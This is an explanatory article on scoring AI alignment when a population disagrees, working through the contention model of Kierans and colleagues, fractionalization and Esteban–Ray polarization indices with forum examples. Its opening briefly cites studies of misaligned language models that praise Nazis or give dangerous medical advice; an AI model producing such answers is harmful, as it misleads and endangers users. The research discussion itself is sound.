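# Using polarization and disagreement indices to score how well an AI system is aligned with a divided population

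## Why a single alignment score is hard when people want incompatible things

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people intend, prefer and permit. The idea is simple for a narrow task with one user. If a driver wants the quickest route home, a navigation app is aligned if it looks for that route rather than one that passes an advertiser's shop. Many developers summarize how well a system is aligned in a single number.

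*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) scores alignment by having one language model grade the answers of others. Its prompt instructs the grader to rate, from 0 to 100, "how well aligned is the model's answer with human values", and any answer below 30 counts as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The phrase "human values" causes little trouble here, because the models being studied praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, and almost everybody would mark such answers down. But if the answer concerns whether a website should delete an insulting post, some people would give it 90 and others 10. The grader still returns a number, because the prompt requires one even when the grader is unsure, and nobody can tell from that number whose values it reflects.

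Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that well-known definitions of alignment use "our" objectives or what "we" want without specifying whether that means all of humanity, a representative group or a single operator. They distinguish direct alignment, a match with the goals of whoever runs the system, from social alignment, a match with the goals of society, counting everyone the system affects. A recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as its owner wants, but also stirs up political hostility is only directly aligned. Social alignment has a target only where society has well-defined preferences, and it often doesn't.

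A single alignment score is hard to define because majority preferences can form a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C; Bea ranks them B, C, A; and Carl ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no policy beats both of the others. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that every rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking either breaks some mild-looking requirement or lets a single person decide the result.

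Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues from such difficulties that researchers can test alignment only against a target stated beforehand, and that human values do not supply a unique, fixed one. People's actual wishes are also hard to discover, and they shift over time, sometimes because AI systems shift them. One reply, which Großmann credits to Gabriel and Keeling, is to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than searching for the one correct set of values, but objects that somebody must then define a fair process. Korinek and Balwit make the more modest claim that a system can be aligned with the comparisons society agrees on, such as that saving lives is good. On unresolved conflicts, they expect the system's choices to be contentious whatever it does. That seems right, and it implies that a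 single score is fairly safe where society agrees, but much of content moderation involves conflicts that society has not resolved.

### A moderation assistant with 100 users

Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. About 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, about 21% preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and about 7% would have left it alone. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. Within the United States and Sweden, respondents who cared most about preventing harm were about 30 percentage points more likely to want removal or suspension than those who cared most about free speech. The post was deliberately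 extreme, and milder ones presumably divide people more.

Suppose an AI assistant decides which posts stay up on a forum with 100 members, and must apply one set of rules to all of them. The members are its population, meaning the set of people a score covers. Some models also count AI systems as members of the population. Two versions of this forum will serve as test cases.

- In the two-camp population, 50 members want strict rules and 50 want lenient ones.
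- In the ten-camp population, the members hold ten different goals with ten supporters each, and no two of the goals are compatible. One can picture ten complete rulebooks, of which the forum can run only one.

Both examples are oversimplified. In *What People Want from Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025), respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (free speech first) to 100 (protection from harm first). National averages ranged only from 37.4 in Sweden to 56.3 in South Africa, with wide variation inside each country. Real opinion has a middle that the two-camp forum lacks. Some matters also come close to consensus. TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) reports that 79% of respondents in the same survey wanted incitements to violence removed. The simplified examples are still useful because a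 reader can check by hand how any formula scores them.

An alignment score can depend on which population is measured. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A and in the other 20% do, but the model reverses the two percentages. Across both groups combined, people and the model each choose A half the time, which is a perfect match, but within each group the model is off by 60 percentage points.

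### Three questions behind one number

An alignment score for the forum's assistant could measure how divided the members are, how far the assistant is from them, or how much of that distance a different assistant could have avoided.

Division among the forum's members is a fact about the people. The owner could measure it with a survey before installing any assistant, and replacing the assistant later would not in itself change how divided they are.

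An assistant's distance from the members of a population depends on both the assistant and the members. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares ten language models with participants in a European survey. For each question, it scores how well a model's most frequent answer over repeated runs agrees with each person's answer, and averages the scores over questions, then over people. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the models' overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745. These scores rank the models, but it is harder to judge whether 0.745 is a good result. Europeans disagree with each other, so no single set of answers could match them all, and the score does not show how high a model could have scored.

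To learn how much a better design could reduce the conflict between an assistant and its users, one has to compare the assistant with its possible replacements. Suppose 50 members of a forum want strict rules and the other 50 want lenient ones. A strict assistant lets down the second group and a lenient assistant lets down the first, so switching between them gains nothing overall. An assistant that deletes posts at random lets down all 100 members, and replacing it with either of the other two would satisfy half of them. The members are equally divided in all three cases, but a better design could reduce the conflict only in the third.

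Whether a conflict is unavoidable depends on which alternative policies count as possible. If each forum member could set a personal filter, strict members could hide rude posts while lenient members kept reading them, and much of the conflict would disappear. Personal filters would not resolve a disagreement about whether the forum should allow rude posts at all. Someone has to list the available policies before judging whether a conflict is unavoidable, and a developer has an interest in keeping that list short, because having fewer alternatives makes it easier to claim that nothing better was possible.

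Treating these questions as one leads to bad decisions. Suppose all the forum's members want strict rules, and the forum then admits an equal number who want lenient ones. The assistant's average agreement with the members drops sharply, even though the assistant has not changed. A manager who blames the assistant for the drop may pay to retrain a system that is already as close to its users as any system could be. A manager could just as easily overrate a careless assistant, because a careless assistant on a harmonious forum can outscore a careful one on a divided forum.

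*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) criticizes most earlier work for treating misalignment as a global property of a system, often one it either has or lacks. The researchers want to know whom a system is misaligned with and on what, and their score adapts a model of public controversy. A summary for general readers, carried by Stuff, gives the example of a self-driving car about to crash. A pedestrian might want the car to brake hard, while a passenger might prefer that it swerve. Telling the engineer to align the car with human values doesn't settle which it should do.

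### Disagreement, diversity and polarization

Even "how divided are the people?" has several meanings, and everyday speech blurs them.

Disagreement means that people's views differ, as when one housemate wants the thermostat at 18 degrees and another wants 21. Diversity is disagreement spread over many views, none of them held by a large group. Thirty colleagues have diverse tastes if they name their favourite films and come up with twenty-five titles. Polarization is disagreement between a few large camps that are far apart, each made up of people who think alike. A village is polarized when about half its residents want a bypass across the meadow, about half want to keep the meadow, and hardly anyone is undecided.

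Head-to-head votes can give the same results for a diverse group and a polarized one. Suppose each member of a forum ranks three responses to a rude post: remove it, label it, or leave it up. Together, the members' rankings are called a preference profile. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) compares two profiles with three options. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank the options in one order, with "remove" first, and half in the reverse order, with "remove" last. A vote between any two options is a tie in both profiles, so a pollster who collects only head-to-head choices cannot tell whether the forum is diverse or polarized.

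AI developers collect much of their feedback by asking human annotators to pick the better of two responses. In the usual method, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers then fit a single reward score to all the picks and train the model to raise it. This method treats conflicting picks as noise around one shared opinion.

Specialists have confused disagreement, diversity and polarization too. In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) discuss a much-studied formula that gives its most extreme value both to a group split between two opposite rankings and to a group in which every ranking is equally common. One earlier team had examined the formula as a measure of diversity, and another had presented it as a measure of polarization. Faliszewski and colleagues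 conclude that it measures only disagreement.

*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) identifies nine senses of "polarization" in the research literature and notes that the list is incomplete. One sense, spread, is the gap between the two most extreme people, so a single outlier can raise it. Another, coverage, treats a population as more polarized when its members hold fewer distinct positions, which makes polarization roughly the opposite of diversity.

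The two-camp forum is polarized on almost any of these readings. The ten-camp forum is harder to classify. It is more diverse, but its members still form blocs, and Faliszewski and colleagues would probably call it fragmented, their word for a society with several clearly separate camps. It has more disagreement, because a member has fewer allies and more opponents, but the two-camp forum has larger blocs and a starker split. A formula that gives each forum one number must either rank one as more divided or rate them equal.

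### Why researchers turned to economics and social choice

Economists and social choice theorists had already spent decades working on how to measure division. Economists, among them Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray in the 1990s, had built measures of how far a society clusters into groups whose members are similar to each other but distant from other groups. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, had measures of agreement among voters. The alternative to using this work was to improvise, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns that improvised ways of handling conflicting feedback may marginalize whole groups of the people a system affects.

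These fields supply indices and axioms. An index is a function that turns a description of a group's views into one number, often between 0 and 1. An axiom is a property that an index must have, stated precisely enough to prove whether it holds. For example, *Condition H*, which *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (2025) treats as basic, requires that an index that ranks one population as at least as polarized as another keep them in that order when both grow by the same whole-number factor. An index that ranks the two-camp forum as more polarized than the ten-camp forum when each has 100 members must therefore still do so when each has 100,000, provided the camps keep their shares.

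*Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) studies elections in which people approve as many candidates as they like. Voters who all approve the same tenth of the candidates agree perfectly, and so do voters who all approve the same half. The researchers therefore want indices that don't depend on how many candidates the average voter approves, but they concede that this is an intuition, not a precise mathematical statement.

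Precision also has limits. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises doubts about whether social choice can settle who counts. *Condition H* can rule out an index whose result changes as the forum grows, but it doesn't help an owner decide whether the population should include people who are insulted in the posts but never joined the forum.

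## The contention model: how likely two random agents are to have conflicting goals

The score that Kierans and colleagues apply to AI began as a measure of public controversy. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) wanted to explain how scientists could insist that evolution was uncontroversial while the American public argued about it. They concluded that a topic is controversial only relative to a population, and they proposed a measure called contention, which is the probability that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances on the topic.

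In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 98% of scientists said that humans and other living things had evolved over time, while 31% of American adults said they had always existed in their present form. Contention over evolution was therefore low among scientists and high among the public. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also applied the measure to votes, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In the Brexit referendum, 51.9% of UK voters chose to leave the European Union, and contention among voters was 1.00. In Gibraltar, where 95.9% voted to remain, it was 0.16.

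People with no stance conflict with nobody in this model, so the choice of population can greatly change the result. For the 2016 US presidential election, contention was 0.89 among voters but 0.31 once Dori-Hacohen and colleagues added the 41.1% of eligible voters who stayed at home. They seem to have counted third-party voters as having no stance in the 0.89 figure, since a near-even split between two candidates alone would score almost 1. The result also depends on which stances the model includes. Utah had nearly the lowest contention of any state when they counted only Trump and Clinton, but the highest when they added the other candidates, because Evan McMullin took 21.3% of the vote there.

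Contention alone puts Brexit in the same class as "The Dress", a 2015 photograph that divided internet users over whether the dress was blue and black or white and gold. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations* (2017), therefore multiplied contention by importance, the share of the population that a topic affects. They tested the product by ranking Wikipedia articles, using 1,551 articles already known to be controversial. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, contention scored 0.649, the same as an older method based on edit wars, and the product scored 0.660. The improvement is small, and neither score is far above chance.

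### From stances to goals

In a February 2022 talk, Kierans and colleagues outlined applying the controversy model to AI. One example was the disinformation bots that Russian propagandists run on social media. The bots serve their operators well but work against most of the people who read their posts.

In a workshop paper later that year, Kierans and colleagues translated the 2017 model term by term. People became agents, which can be humans or AI systems. Stances became goals, and topics became problem areas, meaning single issues on which each agent holds at most one goal. Two agents can therefore be aligned in one area and misaligned in another, like a couple who fight about money but agree on how to raise their children.

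The 2025 AAAI conference version added weights for how much each agent cares about each problem area, as well as simulations and numerical case studies. Kierans and colleagues also list degrees of conflict between goals as one of their extensions, but Jang and colleagues had already allowed stances to conflict partially, and the workshop paper credits them for this.

The boundaries of a problem area aren't always clear. In a 2024 draft, Kierans and colleagues say that people can easily group conditions of the world into problem areas by intuition, but that the grouping is hard to define rigorously. On the forum with 100 members, the owner could treat "insulting posts" as one area, or separate insults aimed at members from insults aimed at outsiders.

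### Calculating the score

The calculation starts with a conflict value, *c*, for each pair of goals, ranging from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Two agents with the same goal have a conflict value of 0, and so does any pair in which one agent has no goal. "Delete every insult" and "delete nothing" would get a 1, while "delete every insult" and "hide insults behind a warning" might get 0.4.

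The contention score for one problem area is the average conflict value over all pairs of different agents. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways to draw one agent and then another, so:

contention score = (sum of *c* over all ordered pairs) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Suppose a forum has four members. Two want strict rules, one wants lenient rules, and one doesn't care. Each strict member conflicts with the lenient one, so two of the six possible pairs conflict and the score is 0.33. Kierans and colleagues call this score a probability, which is accurate if each conflict value is the probability that two goals are incompatible. If the value instead measures how badly the goals clash, the score is an average severity.

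When all the goals are mutually exclusive, one only needs to count how many agents hold each goal:

contention score = (sum of 2 × *n*₁ × *n*₂ over all pairs of goals) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of agents who hold each of the two goals in a pair. The two-camp forum scores 2 × 50 × 50 ÷ (100 × 99), or about 0.505. The ten-camp forum has 45 pairs of camps, each contributing 2 × 10 × 10, so it scores 9,000 ÷ 9,900, or about 0.909. Under this model, the ten-camp forum is therefore far more misaligned, even though the two-camp forum has the starker split. Economists already used this simplified index, which they call fractionalization.

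The model then gives each agent a weight from 0 to 1 for how important each problem area is to them, and multiplies each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of their two weights (the square root of their product). If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly because it reduces the effect of a conflict when one side cares a lot and the other cares little. If either weight is 0, the conflict adds nothing to the score.

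Finally, the overall score is the ordinary average of the weighted scores across all problem areas. An agent's weights can add up to more than 1, so caring about one issue doesn't force it to care less about another. Kierans and colleagues tried making the weights add up to a fixed total, but the scores then depended more on the number of areas than on what the agents cared about.

### The maximum score

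Kierans and colleagues say that an evenly divided population with *k* mutually exclusive goals scores below (*k* − 1)/*k*. The two-camp forum would then score below 0.5 and the ten-camp forum below 0.9, but the published formula gives 0.505 and 0.909.

In their appendix, Kierans and colleagues mistakenly call (*k* − 1)/*k* an upper bound. Their own derivation there gives the maximum for *n* evenly divided agents as *n*(*k* − 1) ÷ *k*(*n* − 1), which is greater than (*k* − 1)/*k* in every finite population because *n* is larger than *n* − 1. As the population grows, the maximum falls towards (*k* − 1)/*k* as its limit.

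The bound is probably left over from the 2017 model. Jang and colleagues draw two people with replacement, so they can draw the same person twice, and that person never conflicts with themselves. Under this rule, the maximum is (*k* − 1)/*k*. The 2025 formula rules out drawing the same agent twice, which makes more sense for small groups, but the old bound no longer applies.

The difference is negligible for a forum with 100,000 members but large for a handful of agents. Two agents with opposite goals score 1, twice the supposed bound. A group of any size also scores 1 if every agent has a different goal and all the goals are mutually exclusive.

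The maximum contention depends on the number of stances, *k*, so Jang and colleagues divide contention by that maximum, (*k* − 1)/*k*. An even split then scores 1 whether there are two stances or ten. The two forums therefore tie, because rescaling removes the difference between their unscaled scores. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues warn that rescaling may complicate comparisons between issues with different numbers of stances.

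### Assumptions

Kierans and colleagues assume that each agent has at most one goal per problem area, that an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody, and that every agent is equally likely to be drawn. They also assume that conflict is symmetric, that goals don't change, and that power relations between agents play no part.

The assumption about agents without goals counts apathy as agreement. If half of each camp on the two-camp forum stopped caring about the rules, 25 members would still want strict rules and 25 lenient ones. The score would drop from 0.505 to 0.126, although nobody had changed sides. The lower score may be reasonable if the other 50 are truly indifferent, but less so if they gave up because nobody listened to them.

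The assumption that conflict is symmetric can also fail. A member who likes crude jokes may not mind that another member wants a quieter forum, as long as nobody enforces quiet, while the member who wants quiet minds every joke. Equal sampling and the lack of power relations are harder to accept when one of the agents is the moderation assistant. The formula treats it as one agent among 101, even though it can delete anybody's post and no member can delete it.

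Assuming fixed goals is convenient for a single survey, but *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues that alignment has to be a dynamic and social process. A contention score reflects goals at only one point in time, so evaluators would have to collect the goals again to see whether the assistant was changing them.

### Five simulations

Kierans and colleagues simulated populations to see how each part of the formula affects the score. Every agent had a goal in every problem area. The goals were fully in conflict and had maximum weight, except where the table lists other values.

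| What the researchers varied | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problem areas, from 1 to 5 | Up to 100 agents; 3 random goals per area; 100 runs per point | Scores vary widely in small groups, then settle at the same level for any number of areas |
| Number of goals, from 2 to 5 | Up to 100 agents; 4 areas; 100 runs per point | Scores rise with the number of goals and approach (*k* − 1)/*k* |
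| Weight of one goal in one area, from 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 areas; 2 or 4 goals each; 100 runs per point; the text gives 1,000 agents, the figure caption 100 | Scores rise with the weight, but less so when there are more areas |
| Share of agents with the first goal, from 0 to 1 | 1,000 agents; 1 area; 2 to 5 goals; other agents divided evenly | Scores peak at an even split and fall to 0 when everybody shares a goal |
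| Conflict values, from 0.25 to 1 | 120 agents; 1 to 3 areas; 1 to 10 goals; random weights from 0.25 to 0.75; 100 runs | Areas with the same average conflict value lead to similar overall scores |

These simulations are useful for checking that the code matches the formula, but they provide no evidence about real people. One can work out nearly all the results by hand. In the first experiment, for example, two agents who each pick one of three goals at random have a two-in-three chance of picking different goals, and averaging over several such areas doesn't change that.

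The simulations also could not have exposed the mistake about the maximum. If agents choose among *k* goals at random, with equal chances, the expected score is (*k* − 1)/*k* for any group of two or more. Individual runs can exceed this value, but the average won't. The experiment on the share of agents with each goal did use fixed, even splits, but with 1,000 agents and two goals the score is 0.5005, too small an excess over 0.5 to see on a graph.

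Kierans and colleagues write that setting one goal's weight to zero effectively eliminates misalignment in that problem area, which is true with two goals but not with four evenly held ones. With four, the other three groups still conflict with each other, and the area's score falls only from about 0.75 to about 0.375. Because of the geometric mean, the score also doesn't change in proportion to a group's weight. With two evenly held goals, lowering one group's weight from 1 to 0.25 only halves the score.

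The random weights in the last experiment affect the score as much as the conflict values do. With those weights, even ten mutually exclusive goals would score only about 0.44, compared with about 0.9 at full weight. A low score can therefore mean that the agents agree, that their goals conflict only mildly, or that the agents don't care much about them.

### A shopping app

The first case study in the 2025 paper has three agents: a customer, a large retailer and the retailer's recommender system, which suggests products in an app. When the customer orders groceries, the app saves time by showing familiar items. Late one night, the app's suggestions lead the customer to buy clearance holiday decorations, which the customer regrets and returns. The retailer also loses money on the refunds, because its recommender is designed to maximize the value at checkout without accounting for returns.

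For food, Kierans and colleagues give every pair of agents a conflict value of 0.1. The weights are 0.8 for the customer, 0.9 for the retailer and 1.0 for the recommender. Multiplying 0.1 by the geometric mean of each pair's weights gives 0.085, 0.089 and 0.095, which average 0.09.

Household goods involve more conflict:

| Pair | Conflict value | Weights | Weighted conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
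| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.25 |

The average of the three pairs is 0.42, and the average of food and household goods is 0.26. But the customer and the recommender alone score about 0.70 on household goods. That 0.70 is more useful for judging whether the app serves its users than the overall 0.26, which also includes the pairing of the retailer with its own recommender and the low conflict among all three over food.

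Kierans and colleagues say that the results match their intuition that the agents are better aligned on groceries. This match was almost guaranteed because they chose all the conflict values and weights themselves, without surveying customers or examining a retailer's recommender. If they had set the conflict between customer and recommender at 0.5 instead of 0.9, the household score would have been 0.32. The example shows how to do the calculation but does not measure how misaligned any shopping app is.

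### A self-driving car and a pedestrian

The second case comes from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public challenge for self-driving cars. A car meets an unexpected pedestrian and must brake or swerve. The case has eight problem areas, including hitting a pedestrian, hitting another vehicle, running a red light and blocking the route. Kierans and colleagues derive the car's weights from the challenge's penalties and estimate the pedestrian's. The car's weight for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50, and the pedestrian's is 0.99. The car's weights for the other areas range from 0.20 to 0.40, and the pedestrian's are at most 0.15.

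The car and the pedestrian both want to avoid all of these events. Since identical goals have a conflict value of 0, the misalignment score should also be 0. In their 2024 draft, Kierans and colleagues removed the conflict value from the formula because the goals were the same, and averaged the weights instead. This gave two agents with identical goals a score of 0.254. In the published version, they fix this inconsistency by assuming that cars and pedestrians may disagree about how to avoid an accident, and they try conflict values of 0.5 and 1.

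The researchers simulated 1,000 agents with different proportions of cars and pedestrians. Even when every car was in full conflict with every pedestrian, the score peaked at only about 0.11 because most of the weights are small. The geometric mean of the weights is about 0.70 for hitting a pedestrian but averages only about 0.14 across the other seven areas, so the average over all eight is 0.21. The score peaks when half the agents are cars, because about half the pairs then consist of a car and a pedestrian, which gives about half of 0.21. With maximum weights, the peak would be about 0.50.

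The 0.11 is calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of safety. In the same population, the score for hitting pedestrians alone would be about 0.35, and including seven areas that pedestrians hardly care about hides most of that misalignment. The 2024 draft also points out that the car could lower its misalignment with the pedestrian by caring less about hitting other vehicles, which would probably cause more accidents. Kierans and colleagues answer that the score accurately reflects what this pedestrian wants, and that passengers and other road users have interests too. That is a fair reply, but it means that a developer who leaves passengers out of the population could improve the score by making the car more dangerous to them.

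### Proposed uses and later work

Kierans and colleagues present the model as a way to analyse conflicts, from family arguments to international relations, and to help design better-aligned AI systems. Developers might use it in training to balance the preferences of different groups of annotators. The most ambitious proposal is that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores on chosen problem areas and preference data.

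A regulator would have trouble enforcing such a rule with the model as it stands. Someone would have to choose the population, the problem areas, the conflict values and the weights, and a company could lower its score by arguing for different choices. The score also requires the AI agent's goals as an input. In an article for general readers carried by Stuff, Kierans acknowledges that these are much harder to learn than people's values, which surveys can reveal, and concludes that nobody can currently know whether an AI system is truly aligned.

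A more modest benefit of the model is that it makes people state what they are measuring, because they can't calculate a contention score without naming a population and a problem area. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviewed research on language technology and sorted papers by what they tried to align systems with, and the most common label was "underspecified".

There seem to be few direct extensions or criticisms of the model from 2025 and 2026. In the 2022 talk, Kierans and colleagues listed real datasets as future work, but three years later the published paper still relied on simulated populations and conflict values that the researchers had chosen. One next step it suggests is applying the score to existing simulations of many interacting AI agents, such as Melting Pot and Concordia. These would supply more complex behaviour, but not the goals of real users.

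## Polarization indices from economics: group size and distance between groups

The contention score rates the ten-camp forum as far more divided than the two-camp forum, which many people would find backwards. Economists had a similar problem measuring income inequality. Suppose six workers earn $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60 an hour. If the three lowest-paid workers all move to $20 and the three highest-paid all move to $50, standard measures of inequality fall, because the gaps within each half have disappeared. But the workplace now has two classes with nobody in between, and it probably feels more divided.

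Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray published a model in 1994 meant to capture this kind of division. It gives extra weight to large groups, which is enough to reverse the ranking of the two forums.

### How the model works

Everybody in Esteban and Ray's model has a position on a line, and people at the same position form a group. The position was originally the logarithm of income, but researchers have since applied the model to other characteristics. Each person feels antagonism towards everyone outside their own group. Antagonism depends on alienation, which grows with the distance between two positions, and on identification, the strength that people draw from the size of their own group. For example, someone who shares a grievance with half the population can do more about it than someone who holds it alone, because a widely shared grievance may lead to a mass movement.

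The model multiplies identification by alienation:

antagonism = (own group's share of the population)^*a* × distance

The exponent *a* sets how much group size matters. With *a* = 0, it has no effect. With *a* = 1, people in a group twice as large feel twice as much antagonism towards the same opponent. Adding up the antagonism between all pairs of people gives the index:

polarization = sum of (own share)^(1 + *a*) × (other share) × distance, over all ordered pairs of groups

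The group's own share has the exponent 1 + *a* because it determines both how many people feel the antagonism and how strongly each of them feels it. Suppose 60 of a forum's 100 members want lenient rules, 40 want strict ones, and the distance between the two groups is 1. With *a* = 1, the lenient group contributes 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.144, and the strict group contributes 0.4² × 0.6, or 0.096. The index is the sum, 0.24.

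Unlike a conflict value, antagonism in this model is not symmetric. Each lenient member feels antagonism of 0.6 towards each strict member, who feels only 0.4 in return. Members of the smaller group feel less antagonism because the formula measures identification only by group size. This is doubtful for small minorities under threat, whose members may identify more strongly with each other because they are few.

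Michael Wolfson independently developed another polarization measure around the same time. It splits a population at the median and measures how separated the two halves are. The measure is of little use for the ten-camp forum because the camps' rulebooks have no natural order and therefore no median.

### The two forums swap places

With conflict values as the distances and *a* set to 0, the Esteban–Ray index becomes the contention score, except that the same person can be drawn twice, as in the 2017 controversy model. The two forums therefore score 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.505 and 0.909.

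If all the goals are mutually exclusive, every distance between groups is 1. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, show that the formula with *a* = 0 then reduces to fractionalization, the probability that two random people belong to different groups:

fractionalization = 1 − (sum of the squared group shares)

With partial conflicts, the same calculation gives a graded version of fractionalization that economists call the Greenberg–Gini index. So before Kierans and colleagues add their importance weights, the contention score measures fractionalization or this graded version, without the extra weight on group size that distinguishes polarization from both.

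With *a* = 1 and a distance of 1 between any two camps, the two-camp forum scores 2 × 0.5² × 0.5, or 0.25. The ten-camp forum scores 10 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.09. Marta Reynal-Querol's version of the index multiplies these numbers by 4, so an even split between two groups scores 1. The table adds two more forums with 100 members and treats all goals as mutually exclusive.

| Forum | Contention score | Esteban–Ray index, *a* = 1 | Reynal-Querol index |
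|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps of 50 | 0.505 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One camp of 90 and one of 10 | 0.182 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Ten camps of 10 | 0.909 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Every member has a different goal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The two-camp forum now ranks as the most divided of the four, and the forum where nobody agrees with anybody ranks as the least. The index is low both when nearly everyone agrees and when people are too scattered to form large groups. The forum with a 90–10 split therefore ties with the ten-camp forum, although choosing rules would be much easier for the owner of the 90–10 forum.

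Bramson, Grim and colleagues list separate senses of polarization that the Esteban–Ray index combines, including the distance between groups, the similarity of people within a group, the evenness of group sizes, and how far a population breaks up into subgroups. The 90–10 forum has few groups of very uneven size, while the ten-camp forum has many groups of equal size, and these two differences happen to cancel out in the index. An owner who also saw the contention score would immediately notice that the forums differ.

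The two-camp forum ranks as more divided than the ten-camp forum only if *a* is above about 0.37. Below that, the ten-camp forum still ranks as more divided. Unless there is an independent reason to prefer a particular exponent, a researcher could get either ranking by choosing a suitable one.

### What limits the exponent

Esteban and Ray used axioms to choose a formula. They described changes to a population that should clearly make it more polarized, then worked out which formulas always give a higher score after those changes. They concluded that only the formula above does, with *a* greater than 0 and at most about 1.6.

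In *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization* (November 2025), Juan Crespo and Armajac Raventós-Pujol work out what each axiom requires of identification and alienation separately. Condition H requires that rankings stay the same when both populations grow by the same factor. It holds only if antagonism is a power of group size multiplied by some function of distance. The other axioms then restrict the power and the function.

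The axioms are easier to follow using the example of a forum where each member has a position on a line from 0 (fully lenient) to 1 (fully strict).

Axiom 1 requires polarization to rise when two small groups merge, provided they are close enough together and small enough compared with the large group. Suppose 60 members are at 0, 20 are at 0.9 and 20 are at 1. If the two strict groups settle on a common position of 0.95, polarization should rise because the forum now has a more unified opposition. With *a* = 1 the index rises from 0.184 to 0.228. With *a* = 0 it falls from 0.464 to 0.456, because the merger removes a small disagreement and the formula gives no extra weight to the larger group this creates. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol prove that the axiom holds whenever *a* is greater than 0 and fails when *a* is 0.

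Axiom 2 is about a group that moves away from a large bloc and towards a smaller one. Suppose 50 members are at 0, 20 are at 0.6 and 30 are at 1. If the group of 20 shifts to 0.8, away from the 50 and towards the 30, the index with *a* = 1 rises from 0.174 to 0.182. The axiom restricts only alienation, which must be convex in distance, meaning that each extra step of distance must add at least as much alienation as the step before it. Plain distance satisfies this because every step adds the same amount.

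The upper limit on *a* comes from Axiom 3, which says that polarization must rise when equal numbers of people move from a central group to two equal groups at the extremes. Suppose 20 members are at 0, 60 are at 0.5 and 20 are at 1, and then five moderates move to each extreme. With *a* = 1 the index rises from 0.112 to 0.125, as the axiom requires. With *a* = 2 it falls from 0.051 to 0.047. The higher exponent gives large groups so much weight that most of the antagonism comes from the moderate group, so shrinking that group lowers the total. For plain distance, Axiom 3 is guaranteed to hold only if *a* is at most about 1.6.

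These results apply to positions on a line, but mutually exclusive goals can't be placed on one, because three or more points on a line can't all be equally far apart. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol had the same difficulty with ethnic groups, so they used a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups. They report that in this setting only *a* = 1 satisfies a version of the polarization properties, which gives the Reynal-Querol index.

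A small calculation illustrates why exponents other than 1 fail. When people move in equal numbers from one of three equally distant camps into the other two, the population gets closer to an even split between two camps, so the index should not fall. With *a* = 0.5, it falls from 0.385 to 0.383 when equal thirds become 36%, 28% and 36%. With *a* = 1.5, it falls from 0.130 to 0.128 when shares of 30%, 40% and 30% become equal thirds. With *a* = 1, it never falls when people move in this way. For camps with mutually exclusive goals, a researcher who accepts these properties therefore has much less freedom in choosing *a* than the full range from 0 to 1.6, and has to rank the two-camp forum above the ten-camp forum.

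### A wider family of indices

Esteban and Ray's proof that only one formula works assumes that people are infinitely divisible, so that a group could consist of half a person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol reject this assumption. Antagonism is something an individual feels, so a group needs at least one whole member. Without the assumption, many more formulas satisfy Condition H and all three axioms.

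The new freedom is mostly in choosing how alienation depends on distance. For example, alienation can be the square of distance or an exponential function of it. Any convex function that starts at zero and never decreases works with every *a* from just above 0 to about 1.6. With squared distance, *a* can go up to about 1.9.

This flexibility matters because the classical index can get a seemingly easy comparison wrong. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol compare two populations of the same size. One has a group in the centre and a group at each extreme. In the other, the people from the centre have moved to within 0.1 of the extremes. Esteban and Ray argued that polarization must increase when a middle class disappears into the rich and the poor. Yet their index gives the population with the intact centre a higher score whenever *a* is 0.3 or more, including the usual *a* = 1. With squared distance,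 the population with the empty centre scores higher for every *a* up to about 1.6.

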